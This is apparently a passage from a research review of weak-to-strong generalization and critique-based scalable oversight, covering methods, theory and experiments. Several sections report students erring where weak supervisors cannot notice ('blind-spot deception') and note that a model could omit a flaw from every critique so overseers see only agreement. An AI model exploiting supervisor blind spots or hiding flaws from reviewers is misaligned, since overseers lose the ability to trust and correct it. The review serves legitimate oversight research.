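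The most realistic test used OlympicArena, a set of olympiad problems whose training questions came without solutions. The supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, solved 37 of 313 test problems. The 70-billion-parameter student solved 49 after training, compared with 27 when the team only prompted it. The student's lead of 12 problems over its supervisor is small. Although the supervisor was much smaller than the student, it had already benefited from a lot of good supervision through Meta's instruction training.

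Unlike maths problems, most requests to an assistant have no final answer on which two models can agree. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China with partners in Beijing and Singapore, gets better training examples from the weak model by changing how that model generates text.

The method needs two copies of the weak model, one from before alignment training and one from after. At each word, it boosts the options that alignment made more likely. Suppose the aligned copy gives word A a probability of 50% and word B 40%, while the unaligned copy gives them 50% and 10%. Normal decoding would favor A, but this technique, called contrastive decoding, favors B because alignment made B four times as likely and left A unchanged. To avoid picking nonsense, the method also excludes any word to which the aligned copy gives a very low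 probability. The strong model first trains on the resulting answers, and then trains with DPO to prefer them to its own.

The researchers used models with about 3 billion parameters to supervise ones with 7 or 8 billion. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, which has about 800 varied instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has difficult prompts from real users. In both, GPT-4 decides whether a model's answer is better than a reference model's. The scores below are win percentages, adjusted for answer length on AlpacaEval 2.

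| Model | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned weak model | 29.4 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 29.3 |
| Strong model, before weak-to-strong training | 32.3 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning on aligned weak model's answers | 33.0 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 25.9 |
| Confidence loss | 21.2 | 32.1 | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| WeakTeacher, the best rival method | 36.8 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 34.0 |
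| Contrastive method, first stage | 38.7 | 57.8 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Contrastive method, both stages | 43.0 | 61.2 | 38.3 | 43.3 |

The student beat its aligned supervisor by 7 to 17 points. When the team replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 as the judge, the scores fell, but the contrastive method still came first. It also did little harm elsewhere, lowering the Qwen student's GSM8K score by a fraction of a point, compared with about 5 points for plain fine-tuning on weak answers.

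In three of the four columns, though, the "weak" model was already better than the strong one before training started. This is very different from supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor. It is closer to the older and easier task of transferring good behavior from a well-trained small model to a larger model with less training.

The baselines are also weaker than they look. The confidence loss left the student far worse than no training, but its designers built it for yes/no tasks, so this result is little evidence of how good the method is. Another baseline, weak-to-strong preference optimisation from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, normally learns from outside data. The researchers making the comparison replaced that data with the weak model's own answers to stay within the weak-to-strong setting, and they acknowledge that this made the method perform worse.

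*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* presents its method as needing no human feedback or explicit reward model, but this is true only of the strong model's training. The weak model was aligned using an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored five candidate answers to each prompt and supplied the best and worst as training pairs. This is defensible, since OpenAI's weak supervisors also learned from correct labels. However, the paper doesn't report a ceiling, meaning the performance of a strong model trained directly on the reward model's judgements. Without it, readers can't calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR) or tell how much was lost by going through the weak model.

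*MACPO* (2024) addresses open-ended alignment by having several weak teachers and strong students learn from one another's answers over repeated rounds. Each model trains towards good behaviour learned from the others and away from its own habitual mistakes. Its authors include researchers at Baidu and Shandong University, but the first and last authors work at Dutch universities, so judged by location it isn't the work of a Chinese group. Because the teachers improve along with the students, outperforming the final teacher is a different result from outperforming the original one. Lang and colleagues and the designers of the contrastive method cite MACPO but don't include it in their comparisons.

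### Correcting answers instead of labelling them

Peking University's Aligner (2024) is the "weak-to-strong correction" that Concordia AI singled out in its 2024 survey. Aligner trains a small model on examples that each contain a question, an answer and a better version of that answer. A large model then answers a question, and the small model reads the question and answer and writes a corrected version.

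Aligner corrects a large model's answers without needing to change its weights, so it can work with a model that is available only through a company's API. The large model doesn't learn anything from this correction alone. The method becomes weak-to-strong training when the corrected answers are used to train the large model.

This approach is attractive because improving an answer is often easier than writing one. A small model that couldn't explain a medical condition might still notice that an explanation leaves out an obvious warning. But as with critique assistance, a small model can fix only the flaws it can recognise. It might tidy up the summary of a million-line program without noticing a security hole in the program.

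OpenAI's three runs and PGR don't fit Aligner well. The corrector and the large model do different jobs, so showing that the combined system beats the corrector means little. It is more useful to compare corrected and uncorrected answers, preferably on tasks where the large model is much better than the corrector. The Peking researchers judged Aligner on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so their scores can't be compared with the accuracy figures for the other methods. Aligner also depends on good supervision during training, because the corrector learns from better answers that a person or a capable model has to write.

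### How far the groups build on each other

Only Lang and colleagues tested other Chinese methods on equal terms. Shi and colleagues reused the training problems from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* but didn't run its method, even though both teams worked on the same kind of maths. It's therefore unclear whether filtering by the weak model's consistency works better than filtering by agreement between the two models.

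Work within individual groups shows more continuity. The Alibaba team has written two papers on weak-to-strong methods. Yao and Liu at Renmin University have co-written at least four, including one on the reverse KL loss, one on related losses and one on the limits of weak-to-strong generalization. Their work is the closest thing in China to a sustained programme on weak-to-strong training. The latest paper, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers theory and how weak-to-strong generalization emerges during pretraining, and doesn't propose a new method.

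Outside China, some of the newest work no longer assumes that nobody can check the answers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), from KAIST in South Korea, Microsoft and Canadian universities, train a larger model by reinforcement learning with a program that checks its answers. They use a smaller model only to speed this up. The method strengthens the part of the larger model's learning that lies in the same direction as the smaller model's changes during its own training. The larger model reached the smaller model's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning needed, then surpassed it. Because the method relies on a checker, it doesn't solve the problem of supervising work that nobody can check.

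Park and colleagues also cite reports from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi and the team behind the GLM models, that have used ordinary on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns, word by word, what a teacher model would have preferred. Xiaomi and DeepSeek used it to combine several specialised teachers into one model. These developers use one model to train another at industrial scale, but the student is meant to match its teacher, whereas weak-to-strong training aims for a student that surpasses its teacher.

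## When does a strong model surpass its weak supervisor, and when does it copy or mislead it?

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model, the student, to reproduce its weak supervisor's labels. A student that did so perfectly would repeat all of its supervisor's mistakes, so any improvement has to come from cases where the student doesn't fit the labels. Theorists have expressed this as an inequality, and researchers at Renmin University of China have done much to extend it. They have also found that a student can beat its supervisor overall and still make new mistakes where the supervisor is least able to notice them.

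### Why disagreement can be a good sign

The original result comes from Stanford University and Microsoft Research. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks in which a model predicts a number and squared error measures how wrong it is. They proved that, under certain conditions,

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

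Here d(f, g) is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs x. The first term is the student's error, the second is the supervisor's error, and the last is the misfit, meaning the disagreement between the student's and supervisor's answers after training. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

Suppose two essays each deserve 10 marks, but the supervisor favours neat handwriting and gives them 14 and 8. The supervisor's average squared error is (4² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 10. If the student's internal representation captures the quality of an essay but not the handwriting, the student has to give both essays the same mark, and the mark that best fits 14 and 8 is 11. The student's misfit, meaning its average squared difference from the supervisor's marks, is (3² + 3²) ÷ 2 = 9. Its error against the true marks is 1² = 1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the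 misfit (10 − 9).

The gain disappears if the student can also represent handwriting, because it can then learn to give the essays 14 and 8. It also disappears if the supervisor is too generous and gives both essays 14, because a student that treats the essays alike can fit those labels perfectly.

The proof is geometric. It treats everything the student could learn as a region and the supervisor as a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. If the region is convex (has no dents) and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

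The "no dents" condition, formally called convexity, requires that the student can also learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn. This holds when developers retrain only a model's last linear layer, but generally not when they retrain the whole network. The other main condition is that the student can learn the truth. Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version of the result for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of labels. It adds error terms that shrink as the student can get closer to the truth and sees more labels.

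The result is attractive because an overseer can measure misfit without knowing any true answers. However, the overseer can't check that the student is capable of learning those answers, and misfit indicates a gain only if the student represents the task better than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened when they kept the original roles but cut the pretraining data sharply, because the smaller network then learned a better representation than the larger one.

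They also tested whether the inequality could help choose between students. They trained the same strong model separately on labels from each of eight small supervisors to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, then picked the student with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. That student was the most accurate, but its error was 1.07, above the 0.90 limit implied by the simple inequality. The other seven students also exceeded their limits, presumably because the strong model couldn't represent the truth exactly.

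*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, offers another explanation, based on the training examples. It distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard ones that only the strong model can use. The strong model surpasses its supervisor by learning from examples that contain both. Suppose a weak reviewer flags a program as insecure because it stores passwords in plain text, and the program also has a subtle flaw in how it checks permissions. The strong model can learn from that label to associate the subtle flaw with insecure programs, and then recognise it in programs with no obvious fault. With too few such examples, the strong model may struggle even with the easy patterns. On this account, an overseer might gain more from choosing the right data than from changing the training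 method.

### Extending the result to language models

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which measures how well predicted probabilities match the labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the divergence underlying cross-entropy. They still needed convexity, which classification models usually lack, so they blended k strong models. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows, but ordinary fine-tuning produces a single model.

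Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both the convexity condition and the requirement that the student can learn the truth. Three of the four researchers are at Renmin University, and the fourth is at Tongji University in Shanghai. Their inequality is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

where each quantity is now an average over training runs as well as inputs. To define ε, they consider all the supervisors that random variation in training could have produced, and take the average of those that could have led to this particular student. ε is proportional to the student's typical distance from that average supervisor, multiplied by its typical distance from the truth.

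The inequality holds for any student, but it guarantees an improvement only when ε is smaller than the misfit. The earlier assumption about the student's abilities has in effect become a requirement that ε be small.

If the student matches the average supervisor exactly, ε is zero, and the gain equals the amount by which individual supervisors vary around that average. Suppose many supervisors give the same essay marks from 8 to 14, with an average of 11. A student that learns to give 11 has removed that variation. If the essay deserves 10, the student is still off by one mark, an error that the supervisors share and averaging can't remove. The same problem arises in human oversight when reviewers all miss the same security hole.

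Xu and colleagues worked out one case fully, using a simplified linear model. As the student grows, ε shrinks to zero and the misfit approaches B(1 − γ), where B measures how much supervisors vary and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the number of weakly labelled examples divided by the number of input dimensions. If B is 1, the gain is 0.75 when γ is 0.25, but only 0.1 when γ is 0.9, because with more weak labels a large student can copy more of its particular supervisor's quirks. A larger student is more certain to gain something, but its gain falls towards B(1 − γ).

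In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the theoretical case for the reverse KL loss, which leaves the student freer to disregard some of the supervisor's answers than the usual forward KL does. Both are versions of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the student gives it 95%, the penalty is about 0.56 under forward KL and 0.33 under reverse KL. The student still has an incentive to copy under reverse KL, because both penalties fall to zero if it also gives 60%, but the penalty for confident disagreement is smaller. Yao, Yang and colleagues proved that, when developers retrain only the last layer of a sufficiently pretrained model, reverse KL guarantees that the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the size of their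 disagreement.

The experiments support this more clearly when the supervisor is unsure. Xu and colleagues moved the supervisor's labels closer to 50%, so that in the most extreme case a 90% label became 50.04%. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy, a close relative of reverse KL, stayed accurate because each label was still on the correct side of 50%. Students trained with ordinary cross-entropy got much worse.

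With normal labels, the results were mixed. Reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in all six comparisons on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between AI answers on which every student scored below 71%. On CAI-Harmless, a cleaner set where students scored above 92%, it did so in only one of six. A combined loss that uses the reverse version only for the supervisor's least confident labels beat ordinary cross-entropy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.03 to 3.2 points. The theory seems most useful where supervision is poor, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

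### Limits on accuracy and calibration

None of these results shows how large the gain can be. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also from Renmin and Tongji, derived a limit in both directions:

supervisor's error − C√misfit ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√misfit

The errors and misfit here are KL divergences, and C is a positive constant. Cutting the misfit to a quarter halves the most the student can gain over its supervisor. Training reduces the misfit, so training too long on weak labels limits how much the student can improve. The limit also allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same margin. Because C has no fixed value, the result shows how the maximum gain shrinks with the misfit but not how large it is.

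The same group examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. For a yes/no task, their theorem implies that the student's calibration error can differ from its supervisor's by at most √(1 − e^(−misfit)). A misfit of 0.01 allows a difference of about ten percentage points, so the bound is loose unless the student almost copies its supervisor. A perfect copy would have the same calibration as its supervisor.

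In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models on CAI-Harmless, stronger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisor improved, the student's accuracy rose, but its calibration error first fell and then rose again. Poor calibration would be a problem for any oversight scheme that sends only the model's uncertain answers to a person. An overseer who chose the supervisor that produces the most accurate student could end up with a student whose confidence is less reliable.

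### New mistakes where the supervisor can't see them

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Super(ficial)-alignment* whether a student might behave well on questions its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. The researchers, from Renmin University and Tencent's WeChat division, included Wei Yao and Yong Liu, who worked on all the Renmin theory papers described above. Counting their 2026 paper on pretraining, the two have worked on at least five papers in three years about when weak-to-strong training works and how it fails.

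In the main experiments, the supervisor taught the student to prefer the harmless one of two responses, and the researchers also gave the student a second, conflicting goal. In the "explicit" version, training pushed the student further towards the harmful response whenever it already leaned that way. In the more realistic "implicit" version, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

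To measure the damage, they compared this student with one trained on harmlessness alone and counted the questions that only this student got wrong. The deception score is the share of these new errors that are on questions the strong model "knows" and the weak one doesn't. A model "knows" an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal causes 200 new errors and 60 are on such questions, the score is 0.3.

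When the student was a reward model, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable students and less capable supervisors. The same pattern appeared in preference training, where the student is given the supervisor's preferred response but not its confidence in that choice. Tests with Llama models of equal size suggested that capability mattered more than size.

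Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as deception, which is too strict a test. If the strong model knows something its supervisor doesn't on 30% of the questions, errors scattered at random would give a score of about 0.3. They checked whether scores rose only because the share of such questions grew. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than that share, especially in the explicit version. This is evidence that errors concentrate on those questions, but it comes from one supervisor, and they ran each experiment only once.

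The word "deception" also suggests intent, which the experiment doesn't measure. In the paper's example, a user asks how to steal electricity. When trained on correct labels, the strong model assigns the harmless response a probability of 99%, and the weak model assigns it 43%. After training on the weak model's preferences, the student assigns it only 53%, and adding the helpfulness examples lowers this to 30%. The student was therefore nearly undecided before the second goal was added. Uncertain or wrong labels can leave a student only slightly favouring the right answer, and almost any competing goal will then reverse its preference. This explanation doesn't require the student to act strategically, but the result is just as bad for an overseer, who sees good behaviour on every question they can check.

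The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Keeping only labels that were correct and confident.** This didn't help, even though a real overseer often couldn't tell which labels were correct.
- **Giving uncertain labels less weight.** This had little effect.
- **Bootstrapping through an intermediate model.** The weak model supervised a medium-sized one, which then supervised the strong one. This lowered the scores consistently and improved accuracy, but didn't eliminate the problem.

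Yang and colleagues also looked for "spontaneous" deception with no second goal. Students made errors in the same area, but the researchers acknowledge that wrong labels from the supervisor could explain this.

A group outside China, from the University of Illinois, Microsoft, the AI company InstaDeep and New York University, has since built on the Renmin work. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) draws on both the deception study and the bias-variance theory. It measures "blind-spot deception", the share of the student's errors on which the student is confidently wrong (giving the right answer a probability below 25%) while the supervisor is unsure (between 25% and 75%). The experiments involved no conflicting goal. They varied whether each model learned by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, and used two preference datasets,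 one of them from Peking University.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9 | 16.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7 | 7.3 |

Students trained by reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuned students in all four comparisons. Fine-tuned students did slightly worse on both datasets when their supervisor was trained by reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning. Students trained by reinforcement learning did far worse with that kind of supervisor on PKU-SafeRLHF but better on HH-RLHF.

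Osooli and colleagues propose the variance of the student's confidence as an early warning, because it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with blind-spot deception across the eight settings. Much of that correlation may be built into the measure, since a student whose confidence usually stays near 50% can't often be confidently wrong, regardless of its supervisor's blind spots. The researchers call the result exploratory because it covers only eight settings, all with Llama models, and they haven't shown that reducing the variance reduces the errors.

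### Do the results carry over to people supervising superhuman models?

In all these experiments, a weak model stands in for a person and a stronger one for a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in this analogy. Pretraining data may already contain human-level answers to the test questions, and a weak model's errors may differ from a person's.

The LessWrong post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) develops the first objection. Today's strong models learned from text written by people, who can already answer science questions and recognise harmful replies. Weak labels may only be prompting the student to act like the most competent people in its training data. If so, the student can reach roughly "the best of what is present in the pretraining data", and the method would help little with questions nobody has answered. The post also mentions that one of the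 researchers on the OpenAI study had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2026 theory paper by Yao and colleagues, models learning a concept too subtle to pick up from scratch. A strong model starting from random settings failed even with correct labels. If pretraining had already pointed it roughly towards the concept, it could surpass its supervisor, until the supervisor's bias stopped further progress. Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo language model families. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining went on.

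These findings support the objection's premise that the gain depends on what the model learned in pretraining, but they don't settle whether it must have learned the answers. Awano and Suzuki (2026), of the University of Tokyo and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, make a weaker assumption in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their strong model starts out knowing a limited family of possible concepts that includes the right one, but not which one it is. Weak labels are enough to identify it, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of the family, not on the much larger number of input dimensions.

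That is encouraging for superhuman tasks, because a model might have the ingredients of an answer that no person has written down. However, the theorem shows only that the student learns the concept efficiently, to within the supervisor's own error, and keeps its other abilities. It doesn't show that the student becomes more precise than its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki tested it only on synthetic data.

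A student doesn't always need pretraining to surpass its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, in a simple linear model, a student can beat a teacher that has overfitted its data just by using stronger regularization. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and limit their claim to language models. But correcting a teacher's overfitting is a modest improvement, and it gives little reason to expect good answers to questions beyond human ability.

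The second objection seems more serious to me given the misfit results, because a student improves on its supervisor only where it can't easily reproduce the supervisor's errors. A language model is unlikely to have learned the particular mistakes of a small GPT-2. But it was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including misjudgements, so it may predict a tired reviewer's errors much more easily. In the essay example, a model that had seen thousands of teachers' marks would have learned that neat handwriting earns extra marks, and could reproduce the 14 and the 8.

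The LessWrong post adds that, as the gap between the models grows, a strong enough student with enough labels should eventually mimic any weak supervisor. It also warns that mimicry gets easier if the student's pretraining data includes text written by the supervisor. The 2026 papers don't test whether students mimic human errors, since their supervisors are small networks or mathematical objects. A direct test would need people to provide the weak labels on tasks where experts can still check the student's answers.

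## Can critiques help people and weaker models check stronger ones?

Some research on critiques uses real people as supervisors, which weak-to-strong experiments rarely do. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code so they would know which errors critics should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did.

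This OpenAI study distinguishes self-correction, in which a model uses a critique to improve its answer, from scalable oversight, in which a critique helps a human judge whether the answer is good. The distinction helps sort Chinese work, because several Chinese papers use the phrase "scalable oversight" for critiques that no person reads.

### Judging critiques instead of answers

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), by Wen, Lou and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, is the clearest Chinese case of people reading critiques. The researchers start from the familiar assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They reason that judging a critique should likewise be easier than writing one, and that judging that judgement should be easier still. They compare this to a manager who assesses subordinates' assessments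 instead of going through all the details.

In their protocol, two people answer a question separately and write down their reasoning. A critic reads both answers, then gives their own answer with reasons, and can side with either person or reject both. A person writing a critique of critique reads the question, the two answers and two such critiques, then gives their own answer. For a third-order critique, the person also reads two critiques of critiques. Because everyone answers the original question, the researchers could mark every stage against the same answer key.

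One of their examples is a reading question about which item on a list doesn't show the value of traditional crafts. One person chose farm tools. Another chose medical pottery, because the passage mentions pottery only for everyday eating and living. A critic reread the passage, found that it describes farm tools as bearing the marks of handicraft, and sided with the second person. By then the dispute had narrowed to a couple of lines, and someone judging the critiques chose medical pottery because it plainly contradicted the passage, though they thought part of the argument against the farm tools answer was weak.

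#### People judging people

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 annotators with bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in scientific or technical subjects. Most had worked full-time labelling data. The study used five tasks of 64 multiple-choice questions each: English reading from CET-6, a test for Chinese university students; Chinese reading and maths from the gaokao, the university entrance exam; and verbal and visual reasoning from the civil service exam. Annotators had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

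One critique of critique takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. Comparing that with one person answering alone would be unfair, so the researchers also held votes that took the same amount of work, one among five answers and another among three critics who had read the same two answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Task | One answer | One critique | Critique of critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
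|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 49.11 | 58.13 | 60.94 | 55.80 | 60.78 |
| Gaokao maths | 66.29 | 82.50 | 90.62 | 81.81 | 86.61 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.56 | 78.65 | 84.38 | 79.69 | 84.38 |
| Visual reasoning | 65.00 | 75.00 | 79.69 | 78.12 | 77.08 |
| Civil service exam | 69.69 | 84.38 | 85.94 | 83.59 | 84.90 |

Concordia AI summarised the result in *AI Safety in China #19* as showing that critique of critique is often easier and more accurate than direct evaluation. That is true if direct evaluation means one person answering alone, or even one critic, but the lead mostly disappears if the same effort goes into collecting more critiques. Each task had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.56 points. Critique of critique beat the vote of three critiques by 4.01 points on gaokao maths, or between two and three questions. On CET-6 it led by 0.16 points, about a tenth of a question,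 and on gaokao Chinese the two tied. Over all five tasks, it led by about five questions out of 320. Luck alone could easily move a score on 64 questions by five points, although comparing methods on the same questions removes some of that noise.

The evidence for ordinary critique is stronger. Three critics voting together scored higher than five people answering independently on four of the five tasks, and by nearly five points on three of them. Reading and comparing other people's reasoning does seem to be a better use of time than starting from scratch. Wen and colleagues also calculated the score people would get by copying the most common earlier answer. Critiques of critiques beat that score by 3 to 9 points, so the critics weren't just following the majority.

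The study also tested third-order critiques on two tasks, scoring 67.19% on CET-6 and 93.75% on gaokao maths. The best votes using the same effort reached 63.28% and 91.15%, so the leads were again around two questions. The direction is consistent enough that stacking critiques may bring a real gain, but the study is too small to measure its size.

Wen and colleagues also take shorter times and higher confidence as signs that judging gets easier. On gaokao Chinese, average time fell from 17.8 minutes for judging an answer to 10.3 minutes for judging a critique of critique, but on maths it rose slightly. Confidence is a poor guide, because on CET-6 it rose from 3.07 to 3.52 out of 5 while annotators still got nearly four in ten questions wrong.

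#### People judging a model that is better than they are

In the experiments closest to real oversight, Wen and colleagues replaced people with AI at every stage but the last. They picked harder tasks, on which two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the annotators. These were the last two multiple-choice questions from gaokao maths papers, usually the hardest, and reading questions from TEM-4, an exam for English majors. The model wrote the answers, critiques of its own answers, and critiques of those critiques.

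| Task and model | Person alone | Model's answers | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao maths, 7B | 43.75 | 46.09 | 53.12 | 56.25 | 54.69 |
| Gaokao maths, 72B | 43.75 | 63.28 | 68.75 | 70.31 | 65.62 |
| TEM-4, 7B | 34.38 | 52.34 | 59.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 |
| TEM-4, 72B | 34.38 | 65.62 | 67.19 | 64.06 | 71.88 |

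People who judged the model's answers did better than the model in all four settings, and far better than they did unaided. This is encouraging and fits the result of Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching trial. But the comparison should have included a voting baseline, since the model can produce seven answers and take the most common one without using any human time. Among people, voting alone raised the gaokao maths result from 66% to 82%.

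The recursive part of the claim has weaker support. With both models, people judging critiques of critiques did worse on maths than people judging critiques. On TEM-4, they did worse with the smaller model but got five more questions right with the larger one. Over the four settings, they got one fewer answer right out of 256. These results give people no reason to prefer a longer chain of AI critiques to a short one.

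Wen and colleagues also removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, because they considered uniform outputs useless for testing critiques. But the questions a model always gets wrong are among the most important for oversight. The filtering also made the two answers shown to a person more likely to disagree, and disagreement is a strong hint about where to look.

Models in the AI-only experiments did not get that hint. When Qwen2.5-14B critiqued a pair of answers that were both wrong, it arrived at the right one 1.1% of the time. The rate was 1.6% for critiques of critiques and 1.3% for third-order critiques. When one answer was right and the other wrong, it ended up with the right one 55.5% of the time, only slightly better than choosing between them at random. Google's Gemma 2 9B ended up with a wrong answer about a third of the time even when both answers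 it read were correct.

Across a range of models and five datasets, AI critiques at every level mostly failed to improve on the model's first answers. Qwen2.5-14B did improve a little at each stage on MATH, from 31.7% to 35.9%, but only on questions chosen because its first answers were usually wrong. This selection tends to make any later attempt look better, so some of the rise may be an artefact.

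All these results also depend on everyone being honest. The annotators were trying to be right, the prompts asked the models for reasons and a verdict, and nobody argued for a wrong answer on purpose. The comparison with a manager works because subordinates usually have different interests and can contradict each other. In the experiments with Qwen, one model wrote the answers and the critiques at every level. If a model had a reason to hide a flaw, it could leave it out of every critique, and the person at the end would see only agreement. In judged debate, an opponent gains by exposing the flaw. Wen and colleagues present their protocol's not being zero-sum as an advantage because the judge can reject both sides, but it also means that no critic gains by finding a mistake.

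### Critics that help a model reason

In most Chinese work on critique models, no person reads the critiques. One of the larger projects, from Fudan University and the food-delivery company Meituan, is *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024). An actor model, Llama 3 8B, attempted a maths problem, a critic model commented on each step, and the actor tried again. To train the critics, the team collected or deliberately created flawed solutions and asked GPT-4o to explain the errors, often after telling it roughly where they were. They kept a critique only if the actor, in ten attempts at revising its answer, got the problem right more than 30% of the time.

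On GSM8K, the actor scored 54.8% alone, 63.3% with a critic of its own size and 76.9% with a 70-billion-parameter critic. On MATH, the corresponding scores were 17.2%, 24.3% and 33.9%. People only checked a sample of the training data. Xi and colleagues call this a scalable oversight technique, but it is nearly the reverse of the oversight problem, because the critic is as large as the model it checks or much larger, and it learned from a model stronger than either.

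They also used the critic during training. The actor revised its failed solutions with the critic's help, and they included the revisions that matched the answer key in its next round of training. The actor then scored 75.5% on GSM8K by itself, compared with 64.6% after the same kind of training without a critic. Using the critic again at test time added only 0.3 points, because the actor had already gained the benefit during training.

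Fudan and ByteDance's Seed team followed this up with *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained the critic by reinforcement learning and did not need GPT-4o. They began by rewarding the critic whenever the actor's revised answer was correct. Depending on the exact reward, the resulting critics either hardly ever got the actor to change an answer or pushed it to change too many, including right ones. Neither kind had learned to tell good answers from bad. So the team first rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether an answer was right, and only afterwards for useful feedback. They report gains of 9.02% on familiar kinds of task and 5.70% on unfamiliar ones for Qwen2.5-7B.

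*Critique-RL* describes this as training without stronger supervision, and it's true that no stronger model writes the critiques. But both rewards depend on an answer key, which is about as strong as supervision gets. The critic doesn't need the key after training, but nobody has shown how to train such a critic in a field where the answers aren't known, or whether one trained on maths with an answer key can be trusted there. Similarly, *DeepCritic* (2025), from Renmin University, presents critics as a route to scalable oversight because human feedback will become too costly and difficult, and then sends the critiques back to the model that wrote the answer.

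Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Alibaba's Qwen team tried to make a strong model a better critic by training it on its own output (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*). When simply asked for a critique, Qwen2.5-72B often approved wrong maths solutions, but it did better if it first saw a correct solution to the same problem. The researchers collected critiques it wrote this way, kept those whose corrections passed the model's own check, and trained it on about 170,000 of them without the correct solutions. On a test made up only of other models' wrong solutions, the trained model corrected 50.0%, up from 39.7% before training. When it reviewed its own solutions, the share that ended up correct rose by only 1.2 points, to 62.9%.

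Wen and colleagues cite this paper under an earlier title, "Enabling scalable oversight via self-evolving critic". The newer title doesn't mention oversight, though the introduction still does, so someone counting safety papers by title would include the earlier version but miss the newer one.

The Shenzhen and Qwen researchers also worried that existing tests of critics were too easy to pass. CriticBench, an earlier benchmark, gave a critique credit if its verdict on a solution was correct. For *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators examined a sample of these critiques and judged that about a third of those with correct verdicts were still bad. A critic can correctly call a solution wrong for a reason that makes no sense. *RealCritic* therefore scores a critique by whether the model can use it to reach a correct answer.

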